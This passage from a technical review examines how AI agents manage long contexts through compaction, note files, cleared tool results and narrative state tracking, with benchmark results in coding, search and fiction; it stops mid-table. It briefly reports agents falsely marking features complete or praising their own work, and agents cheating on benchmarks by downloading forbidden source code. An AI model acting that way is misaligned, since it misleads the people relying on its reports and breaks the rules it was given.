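Zhang and colleagues argue that compaction fails when a task needs details from throughout the input. The agent's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs is weak support for this, because the 32,000-token input fits easily in GPT-5's window and the agent probably never compacted it. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when given the whole input. The hard part is comparing thousands of pairs in one pass. A program does that without error once the entries have labels, which is why the score rises to 43.9 with code alone.

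A file and ordinary tools are enough for finding a few facts. OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when its input was in a file, slightly more than any recursive version, and 0 when the input was in its prompt. One level of recursive calls raised the score on OOLONG by 12 points, but the test had only 50 questions, so the gain could be chance. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, but the rise from 0.1 to 58.0 is too large to be chance.

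More levels of calls are not always better. Using DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, the reproduction *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, answers in the wrong format, long delays and very high token use. In the original experiments, extra levels made a clear difference only on OOLONG-Pairs. The method also requires a model that writes such programs well. The small Qwen3-8B struggled until Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples, which raised its scores by a median of 28%.

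### Dropping what the disk already holds

A harness can also use the distinction between needed and findable text to choose what to delete from the window. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes Context Window Lifecycle, a scheme in which the agent labels its work as it goes and a program uses the labels to remove text, without a model summarizing the history.

The agent marks the start and end of each stretch of work, or episode, and classes it as exploration or action. Reading files to find a bug is exploration, and editing the code to fix it is action. When an exploration ends, the agent writes a short description of what it learned. When an action begins, the agent names the explorations it relies on. Once the input exceeds its budget, the program proceeds as follows:

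1. It picks the oldest finished action, because the edited file on disk already holds the result. Only if there is none left does it pick the oldest exploration, and never one that a remaining action relies on.
2. From that episode, it removes the bulkiest search results and listings first, then file contents and command output, and finally the whole episode. For explorations, it starts with the model's reasoning.
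3. After each removal, it counts the tokens again and stops as soon as the input fits.

The program never removes the user's messages, so a rule like Yue's would have stayed in the window. If those messages alone are too long, the program reports the problem instead of cutting them.

In a test that capped the context at 80,000 tokens, one agent completed 89 tasks in a single session that used 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task in a separate session. The result shows that a long history need not interfere with new work. It does not show that the agent could still use something it had learned eighty tasks earlier, because the comparison implies that the tasks did not depend on one another.

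The scheme also depends on accurate labels. The program may delete findings too early if the agent marks an exploration as an action, and it may delete an exploration that the agent relies on but fails to name. Frequent small deletions are also expensive because each one breaks the prompt cache. Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that this can cost more than not using a cache at all when the input stays close to its ceiling.

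### How notes fail

Note-keeping can fail because the agent never writes a note, never rereads it, lets it go out of date, or records something false. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured several of these failures with linked sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user agrees on a partial refund with the agent in one session but asks it not to pay yet, and the agent has to pay that amount in a later session. A program checks that the amount appears nowhere in the later session, so the agent can know it only from a stored record. Agents without a stored record failed all these tasks.

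For the IT tasks, Mishra and Mishra used a store that keeps a list of individual facts, and they filled it in two ways. With extraction rules written by hand for each subject, agents solved every task that needed several facts. When a general-purpose model chose what to record, agents solved 40% of those tasks, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught. An agent that takes notes can leave out facts it will need, as can one that writes a summary.

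Facts that changed between sessions caused the most trouble for stores that only add records. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved when the task needed the latest value of a changed fact. Each range covers the three subjects, with gpt-4.1-mini as the agent.

| What the store does | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Returns all earlier sessions in full | 95–100% |
| Overwrites a fact when it changes | 75–100% |
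| Rewrites a summary after each session | 70–100% |
| Overwrites facts, and also searches old records | 50–80% |
| Searches old records for similar text | 35–70% |

Notes can also contain rival statements. A search returns both the old address and the new one without showing which is current. Adding search to the store of facts made results worse, because the search brought back old values that the store had already replaced. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same weakness with search, though less predictably. A smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 also found this weakness. The summaries did well here because each rewrite kept the latest value, but they covered only a few short sessions.

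The remedy is to edit notes in place, as the NorthCUA agent does when it replaces a note. Anthropic's optional instruction for its memory tool is to keep the folder current and delete files that no longer matter. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a new scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and stored notes, then tidies the notes. Overwriting a note loses the reason for the change, so the example file keeps its list of dropped ideas separate from its status.

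An agent can also retrieve the right note and not act on it. In the sessions with changed facts, the search returned the correct latest value 55 times, and the agent did not use it in 25 of those cases (45%). The true share is probably a little lower, because a person who checked 100 sessions found seven in which the automatic count had missed the agent's use of the value. In some of the remaining cases, the agent likely picked the old value from the same results.

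Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, found that coding agents neglected their notes even more. They examined 8,000 recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which agents worked with one of three memory systems. A judge model compared each note that reached an agent with what the agent could already see, then tracked what the agent did. Most notes were irrelevant, and agents did not use between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory.

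This null result is only limited evidence about progress files. Each SWE-bench task is a single bug, usually short enough to fit in one window, so an agent rarely needs anything from an earlier session. In two of the systems, most notes repeated text that the agent could still see. When agents acted on a note, it helped far more often than it misled them. Agents used notes harmfully in only 16 attempts, and five of those still succeeded.

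Sometimes the agent does not check its notes at all. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) gave four models a six-turn conversation containing five constraints, but let them see only the recent part of it. Without notes, they recalled none of the five, even when the prompt warned them that the history was cut short. With tools for saving and looking up facts, they recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model. The store kept every fact, and the misses came from how the models read it. Silently skipping duplicates as the models saved them raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5.0, probably because duplicates had crowded out other facts in the search results.

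The simplest method, instructing the models to restate every constraint in each reply, worked best. They recalled all five constraints in all twenty runs. The list was always in the recent part of the conversation, so the models never had to decide to look it up. With a hundred constraints of 20 tokens each, however, every reply would add 2,000 tokens to the history, and a file would be a better place for most of them.

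False notes do the most harm when the agent has no reason to doubt them. Mishra and Mishra replaced some customer-support records with outdated ones. When 30% of the records were outdated, the share of tasks solved by agents using the store that combined facts and search fell by 25 percentage points. Such records lead agents to act confidently but wrongly, such as by sending a parcel to an old address. This result does not conflict with the 16 harmful cases among 8,000 coding attempts, because those arose naturally, whereas Mishra and Mishra set the error rate deliberately.

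In long projects, false notes often come from the agent's own claims of success. A developer's summary of Anthropic's advice, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes agents that mark features as complete without testing them as a user would, and later sessions that see the progress so far and declare the whole project finished. Software can check that a note has the right format and refers to a real source, but *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) acknowledges that its checks cannot guarantee that the content is correct or complete.

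Anthropic's documentation therefore tells agents to mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end. The engineer who built applications with Opus 4.5 gave the testing to a separate agent because models tended to praise their own work. That agent also approved faulty work at first, and its judgments became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. In the tide example, each finished item names its test, so the next session can run the test before relying on the entry.

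## Reliability in long technical work

Software and research projects often come with tests that show whether the work is finished, so researchers can measure whether an agent that compacts its history completes as many tasks as one that keeps everything. In these comparisons, the strongest models score nearly the same either way, while weaker models often do worse with compaction. But many of the tasks are short, and the agent can usually look up forgotten details in its files.

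### Six sets of tasks in small windows

Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks, first with the full history and then under increasingly tight context limits. Each compaction left only the original task and the model's own notes on how to continue. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, for example, the agent compacted at 36,000.

Three of the sets cover software work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 more in nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. FRAMES contains 824 questions that each need facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. In τ²-bench, the agent handles 184 customer-service cases, talking to a simulated customer and following a company's policy. BFCLv3 contains 200 conversations in which the agent must use details from earlier turns to operate tools.

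The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the full history and at the tightest limit for each set.

| Tasks | Tightest limit (tokens) | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, tightest limit | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16,000 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 16,000 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
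| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16,000 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES | 16,000 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 | 12,000 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| τ²-bench | 8,000 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

Each model was tested under 22 combinations of limit and task set. Opus 4.5's score changes ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's from −3.3 to +4.4. Opus 4.5 lost more than 2 points in one combination, and GPT 5.6 Sol in five.

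Opus 4.5 gained at all four limits on Terminal-Bench, but with 89 tasks even the largest gain, 5.6 points, is only five more solved tasks. The losses on FRAMES are more convincing because both models did worse at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points, on a much larger set. An agent answering FRAMES questions has to keep track of facts from several articles until it replies, whereas an agent fixing a bug saves its progress in the code.

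Most of these tasks are too short to be a hard test of compaction. With the full history, GPT 5.6 Sol's median run reached 18,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 10,000 on FRAMES. On the four sets tested at a limit of 48,000 tokens, the median run never compacted. At 16,000 it compacted once or twice, although one run did so 61 times. Each compaction covered only about 12,000 tokens of history, and in the tests with planted rules, summaries kept far more from a history of that size than from one of 100,000. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do ordinary tasks in a small window, but much weaker evidence about a job of several million tokens.

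The tight limits did not always save money at list prices. On SWE-bench Verified, a limit of 16,000 tokens cut the cost of running Opus 4.5 from $420 to $313, but it raised the cost of running GPT 5.6 Sol from $168 to $203, mainly because the model wrote 5.3 million output tokens instead of 3.1 million. Belcak and colleagues estimate that short contexts cut the cost of the long-horizon tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, but this estimate depends on the assumption about providers' costs described earlier.

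They also found that ordinary summaries were poor compactions. A model asked to summarise tends to give every fact equal weight and to dwell on whatever the history repeats. The compactions that preserved accuracy best contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, a list of conditions for calling the task complete, and pointers to the relevant files. Including next steps seems to conflict with Min and Chen's finding that they are among the least reliable parts of a summary. The strength of the model may explain the difference, since Min and Chen worked with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, but nobody has compared the two kinds of summary on the same tasks.

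### Compacting after every action

In a more extreme version, the model starts each step with only the task and a short description of the state of the work. It takes one action, reads the result and rewrites the description. The harness then discards the rest of the conversation and starts the next step. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with this method, with the full history and with the best of the four limits above.

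| Model and tasks | Full history | Best limit | After every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The "best limit" column makes compaction look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked the best of four results. The last column does not have this bias. In those runs, the median task never needed more than 7,000 to 9,000 tokens at once, and the largest needed 37,000. With the full history, the longest runs reached 130,000 to 200,000 tokens.

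The loss is surprisingly small given how often the model rewrites its notes. If each rewrite kept a given fact with a probability of 98%, about a third of the facts from the first step would be gone by the end of a 20-action task. Either the models copy their notes more faithfully than that, or they can do without many of the facts. The second is plausible here because both sets consist of software tasks, in which the agent can reopen a file or rerun a test. Belcak and colleagues did not try the method on FRAMES, where even mild compaction lowered accuracy.

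They propose training models to work this way from the start, and call the result a semantic state space model. Older state space models carry the past forward in an internal vector of numbers, whereas this one would use a plain-language description that people could read and check. They conclude that models do not need long contexts, though they acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from them.

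### Models that cope less well

The same limits hurt performance more in five open models, which the researchers ran in compressed form on a small desktop computer. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 | Limit of 32,000 | Limit of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
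| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

Qwen 3 Coder Next collapsed because its long outputs left little room for useful work between compactions. On Terminal-Bench, however, it solved 30.3% of tasks with a 16,000-token limit, slightly more than the 29.2% it solved with the full history. Step 3.7 Flash lost more than 13 points on both sets. A limit that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

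*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) sorted data-analysis agents by behaviour and found a similar split. Compaction barely changed the runs of agents that investigate thoroughly. Among agents that tend to stop early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. Some agents did better with compaction, including GPT-5.4, which gained 6.4 points on one set of tasks. But runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls, and the rewritten inputs could not reuse the provider's cache.

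Training may narrow the gap. *AutoCompact* (2026) gives a coding agent an action for compacting its own history and trains the agent to use it. The model first learns from recorded runs in which a judge has corrected the timing of the compaction, the text of the summary and the steps that followed. It then practises on coding tasks and receives a reward only when it completes them. The trained model's pass rate fell when its requests for compaction were ignored, so it had come to depend on compaction and its gains did not come only from better coding.

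### Runs with many compactions

Harder tasks put more strain on compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, also cited in the sections on compaction and lost rules, used three sets of tasks that take an agent hours and produce several hundred thousand tokens on average. All the agents ran in the same harness, OpenCode.

| Tasks | What the agent does | Part used | Runs per setting |
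|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper | 3 of 20 papers | 6 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilds a program that it can run but not read | 2 programs | 4 |
| PostTrainBench | Trains a small language model to score better on a test | 2 models, 3 tests | 12 |

The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 5, 15 and 28 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens, and two or fewer at 380,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted only about once per run even at 160,000, so its scores are weak evidence about the effects of compaction.

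The threshold made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is better evidence than the runs with short histories, since GPT-5.4 did about as well with 15 compactions as with two. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level, and its PostTrainBench results varied too much to draw a conclusion.

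Getting stuck could cause both the frequent compactions and the low score. In its runs with the most compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex spent most of its time rerunning the same tests and rereading the same files, and a stuck agent will fill its window more often. But this cannot fully explain the gap between thresholds, because the researchers set the thresholds themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex may write worse summaries, which would fit with how many rules it dropped. Developers may also have trained the models with million-token windows on more examples of continuing after a compaction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these last two explanations.

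The same paper compared five ways of compacting at the threshold of 160,000. The table shows the two OpenAI models' PaperBench scores, where 1 is a complete reproduction. None of the methods clearly changed Opus 4.6's score.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Own summary, with old tool results cleared as the run goes on | About the same | About the same |
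| Own summary, with the full transcript saved to disk | About the same | 0.24 |
| Own summary, written without the earlier reasoning | 0.43 | About the same |
| Summary by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Saving the transcript helped none of the models, perhaps because the agents did not detect what information they had lost, though the paper does not test this. Haiku's summaries lowered the OpenAI models' scores by 16 and 20 points but did not measurably lower the score of Opus 4.6, which, like Haiku, is an Anthropic model. A developer considering a cheaper summariser would have to test it with the particular model that will use its summaries.

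These comparisons rest on very few runs. Six PaperBench runs per setting are enough to detect a drop of 20 points, but not one of 5. The scores count only runs that ended in a valid submission. Failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no method failed consistently more often than the others. A language model graded the PaperBench code without anyone running it, so a high score means that the code looked right to the grader, not that it works.

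### Clearing tool results instead of summarising

The JetBrains study mentioned earlier, *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), in which placeholders for old tool results worked as well as summaries, also compared their costs. It ran the coding agent SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task. One version kept the full history. Another replaced every tool result older than ten turns with a short placeholder but kept all the model's reasoning and actions. The third used a model to summarise older turns, 21 at a time, and kept the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

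| Model | Full history | Old tool results cleared | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

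Clearing tool results and summarizing each roughly halved the cost in four of the five rows. The solve rate changed by a statistically significant amount only for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, falling 4 percentage points when the harness cleared tool results and 9 points with summaries. The paper's conclusion that neither method significantly reduces performance therefore does not hold for that model.

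Summaries cost more, partly because writing them made up as much as 7% of the total cost and partly because they made the runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with cleared results.

The number of results to keep when clearing needs to be tuned for the agent. In another agent, OpenHands, performance fell sharply when the harness kept ten results, and matched that of summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58. OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a command in the history, where they take the place of useful results. The researchers also combined the two methods, clearing results throughout and summarising only after a much longer stretch of turns. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

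The models in this experiment are now old, and all the tasks involve software, where long tool outputs make clearing especially effective. A newer method for coding agents, *CliffCompaction* (2026), applies the same idea with fixed rules, cutting down long tool calls and their outputs once the history reaches a threshold. The paper reports that this can match or exceed the performance of a full history at a lower cost.

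### Search agents that give up too early

Searching the web for an obscure fact leaves an agent with a long history that includes many failed queries. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models fail at such tasks. They gave the agents up to 100 turns per question and ran most experiments five times. A judge model classified each run by whether the agent gave up, answered with stated doubts, answered confidently, or reached the limit without answering. Its labels matched those of human readers in 98.7% of 300 cases.

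Early mistakes were mostly confident wrong answers. As the history grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered answers they described as unverified, long before their windows were full. They did so even on questions that the same model had answered correctly in most of its other attempts, so difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern. Among histories of similar length, agents with more failed attempts gave up more often. Asking them to continue barely helped. On BrowseComp, the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

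Shortening the history helped much more. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 BrowseComp questions, in percentages except for the last column. Each sub-agent in the last row does part of the search in a separate window and returns only a summary of its findings.

| Method | Correct | Gave up or doubtful wrong answer | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
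| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| All tool results but the latest deleted at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| Tool results kept for the latest three turns only | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

With summaries, the agent almost never gave up, but in 38% of runs it was still searching when it reached the limit. Xia and colleagues therefore see compaction as a way to search longer, using more than twice as many tool calls. The threshold mostly affected how the agent failed. Raising it from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens changed accuracy only from 46.6% to 45.0%, but unanswered questions fell from 38.0% to 16.0%, while cases where the agent gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer rose from 2.4% to 20.2%.

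The best method depended on the model. For GLM-4.7, which is weaker at such work, sub-agents scored 44.0% on the same questions, compared with 49.0% for plain summaries. Averaged over all three question sets, sub-agents were the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7.

An agent can also avoid the problem without compacting. The researchers had each model attempt every question eight times with the full history, discarded attempts that ended with the model giving up or expressing doubt, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5 then got 62.3% of the BrowseComp questions right, compared with 52.7% when the vote included every attempt. But eight attempts need about 170 tool calls per question, three times as many as one run with sub-agents. All of these results come from open models, because the makers of the leading closed models hide the reasoning the judge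 would need to read.

These results also help explain the longer runs that Lindenbauer and colleagues saw. In both studies, agents kept going longer once a summary had replaced the record of failed attempts. The extra work often turned up the answer in web search, but in bug fixing it mostly added cost.

### Whether the benchmarks are too easy on compaction

The title of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* refers to its explanation for the steady scores. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs:

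1. In the usual tests, the agent gets one goal at the start, and no user changes it later.
2. The agent saves its work in files, which survive compaction.
3. After compaction, it can recover most of what the summary dropped by rereading those files.
4. Its score therefore suffers little even when the summary is poor.
5. In real sessions, users add and change instructions as they go, and most of these exist only in the transcript.
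6. Scores on the usual tests therefore overstate how reliable compaction is in real sessions.

*CompAct-Bench* tests the third step directly. It compacts SWE-bench runs at three points and lets the agent take only as many further actions as the original, successful run needed. It then repeats the test without the summary, and finally without the summary or the changed files, so that the agent starts again from the untouched project. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

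| Share of the run completed at compaction | No files, no summary | Files only | Files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| 75% | 15.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |

Late in a task, the files alone raised the success rate from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points, so most of what the agent needed was on disk. The trend was the opposite for web searches, where the findings exist only in the history. Success after compaction fell from 52.9% at the early point to 34.6% at the late one.

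Saved files do not guarantee success, however. The agent also works with them in the same benchmark's 25 office tasks, but these had the lowest success rate. The twelve models that wrote summaries averaged 32% on them, compared with 74% on coding and 43% on search. The office histories were also the longest, at about 123,000 tokens on average. When a summary left out something essential, agents in failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work, a serious mistake when the number of actions is limited.

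That limit also helps explain why compaction hurt these searches but helped those that Xia and colleagues studied. *CompAct-Bench* uses only tasks that the agent could already solve, and the agent had no spare actions for finding lost facts again. Xia and colleagues used questions of every difficulty and let the agent search for up to 100 turns. Compaction therefore seems to hurt searches that were already going well and help those that the agent was likely to give up on.

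The fifth step is harder to judge, because few tests include a user. In τ²-bench a simulated customer talks to the agent throughout, and both models scored about the same with a limit of 8,000 tokens as with the full history. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the cases are brief, the agent can ask the customer again, and bookings and orders stay in the company's database, much as code stays on disk. The analysis of real coding sessions showed that summaries often drop instructions about how to work, but it did not measure whether the finished software was worse. A test of that would need users who change their minds halfway through a long task.

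Scores can also stay level while the agent breaks the rules of the task. On ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, the researchers recalculated the scores, giving zero to every run that had cheated, for example by downloading the original program's source code. The uncorrected scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, regardless of the number of compactions. The corrected scores were 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction, 0.14 below in runs with four to seven, and 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more.

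Longer runs have more compactions and also more chances to cheat, so these figures do not show that compaction caused the cheating. Compaction mostly did not cause it for Opus 4.6, since 10 of its 12 runs that broke a rule on ProgramBench did so before the first compaction. For the two GPT models, 20 of the 21 runs that broke a rule did so after the first compaction, usually after a summary had omitted that rule. But their summaries omitted most of the rules almost every time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that compaction caused the violations.

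## Reliability in long creative writing

A contradiction in a novel doesn't trigger an error message. If an agent gives a character blue eyes in chapter 2 and green eyes in chapter 30, it simply goes on to chapter 31, and only a reader who remembers both chapters will notice.

In a long story, physical details are the easiest thing to keep consistent. The timeline also has to make sense, the narrator's voice has to stay recognisable, and a mystery introduced in chapter 4 has to be resolved. Characters must act only on what they know, so notes that record the facts correctly can still lead to errors if they omit who knows them. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a desk drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. A model whose notes give only the key's current location may have Leo look in the book, even though he doesn't know the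 key was moved.

An agent can search a manuscript as it searches code, but a scene about a party contains no cue to look up the host's fear of dogs, established in chapter 6.

### ConStory-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often models make such mistakes. Their test, ConStory-Bench, which appeared in March 2026, has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a bare plot idea, and others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. The test sorts errors into 19 kinds, grouped in five categories. The examples in the table come from stories that models wrote.

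| Category | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, presence in two places at once, missing or illogical causes, abandoned plot threads | A box of books bears the date 1983, but the donor gave them away in the 1970s |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities | A narrator has hitchhiked for ten years, then for six |
| World | Rules, social norms, geography | An opera house is a forgotten ruin, then full of life |
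| Factual detail | Appearance, names, numbers | Blue eyes turn emerald |
| Narrative style | Perspective, tone, style | A paragraph switches between third and first person |

The opera house may not be an error. The later passage begins "It happened on a night when", so the narrator could be remembering the building's better days. The test also cannot distinguish a deliberate contradiction, such as a surprise ending, from a mistake.

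The model o4-mini checks each story, using separate instructions for each category. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and keeps the pairs it classifies as contradictory. It quotes both passages and records their positions so that a person can review the result.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found about 17% of them according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its table. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful editor would find.

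Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the test reports consistency error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A story of 40,000 words with 12 contradictions has a density of 12 / 4, or 3. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
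| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.30 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because it stopped after about 1,200 words. If the checker is as accurate on natural errors as on planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table (0.88 / 0.55). All these models are now at least a generation old.

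Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common. Factual errors tended to appear in the same stories as characterisation errors, while style errors occurred independently of the others. In two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning the models were less certain of each next word. A harness could use higher entropy as a signal to check a passage, if the model's provider reveals the word probabilities.

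Li and colleagues write that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their averages mostly lie a little earlier. For six of the seven kinds of error they tracked, the original fact came about 20 to 24% of the way in and the contradiction 34 to 49%. If the two passages fell at random points, the later one would on average be two thirds of the way through. The contradictions may come earlier than that because models make more mistakes in the first half, or because the checker misses more of them towards the end. In the seventh kind, confusion of perspective, the two passages were usually close together, so better long-range recall would not prevent it.

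### Why a judge undercounts errors in a novel

Checking a whole novel for contradictions means comparing many passages with one another, and models did badly on that sort of task in OOLONG. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, September 2026) found that such checks report too few contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged complete stories by an early version of the paper's writing system and listed about 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The rate per 10,000 words fell from 1.8 to 0.9, which made the longest stories seem the most consistent.

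Their remedy is to check about the same amount of text for errors in every story, whatever its length. They insert a marker roughly 10,000 words before the end, and the judge may report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The earlier passage can be anywhere in the story. In a 100,000-word story of 40 chapters, the judge looks for errors in the last four chapters and uses all 40 as evidence.

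This works only if the judge can recall the early chapters. Wan and Chen tested that by planting 120 pairs of contradictory statements, up to about 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120 and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge had found 93% of such pairs in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the stronger judge may still miss subtler contradictions.

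The judge also reports too many errors. It flagged a contradiction of the expected kind in a quarter of the control stories, which contained pairs of consistent statements, and it listed each planted contradiction under about four kinds of error on average. Wan and Chen therefore report two densities. One counts every reported contradiction, and the other counts how many of the 19 kinds of error occur, as the released ConStory-Bench program does, so a second mismatched eye colour does not raise it.

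Small changes to the judge's instructions can greatly change the number of reports. On 20 stories of 10,000 words, placing the marker before the first chapter produced nearly three times as many reports as leaving it out, with about the same accuracy. A density is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same judge with the same instructions.

### One chapter with a state file

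Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record called the narrative state. It records each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition; past events that the outline does not mention; and unresolved plot threads, such as an unanswered question.

Before the first chapter, the model writes an outline with a description and a target length for every chapter. The outline then stays fixed. Each chapter goes through these steps:

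1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the whole outline and the current state. It includes no text from earlier chapters.
2. The model can read up to three earlier chapters in full and run up to five searches, each of which returns eight short passages.
3. It writes the chapter. A program rejects any draft that is more than 20% above or below the target length.
4. If it notices a contradiction, it can replace the exact words in this chapter or an earlier one, up to three times.
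5. It updates the state once, by overwriting the entries of characters who have changed, adding events and promises, and removing the promises that the chapter has kept.

One test story follows Kaelen, who carries a stone that sings whenever he meets another of six chosen heroes. In chapter 1 the model added a promise that the stone must respond to the others. In chapter 2 the stone sang for a woman called Nerys, so the model recorded the event and removed the promise. The prompt for every later chapter included that event.

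### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

The baseline at every length is a rolling summary, the method closest to compaction in a coding agent. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far, then writes the next chapter from the outline and that summary alone. Both methods used the same outlines for 100 prompts, or 50 at the longest length. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the final stretch of each story.

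| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, state | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
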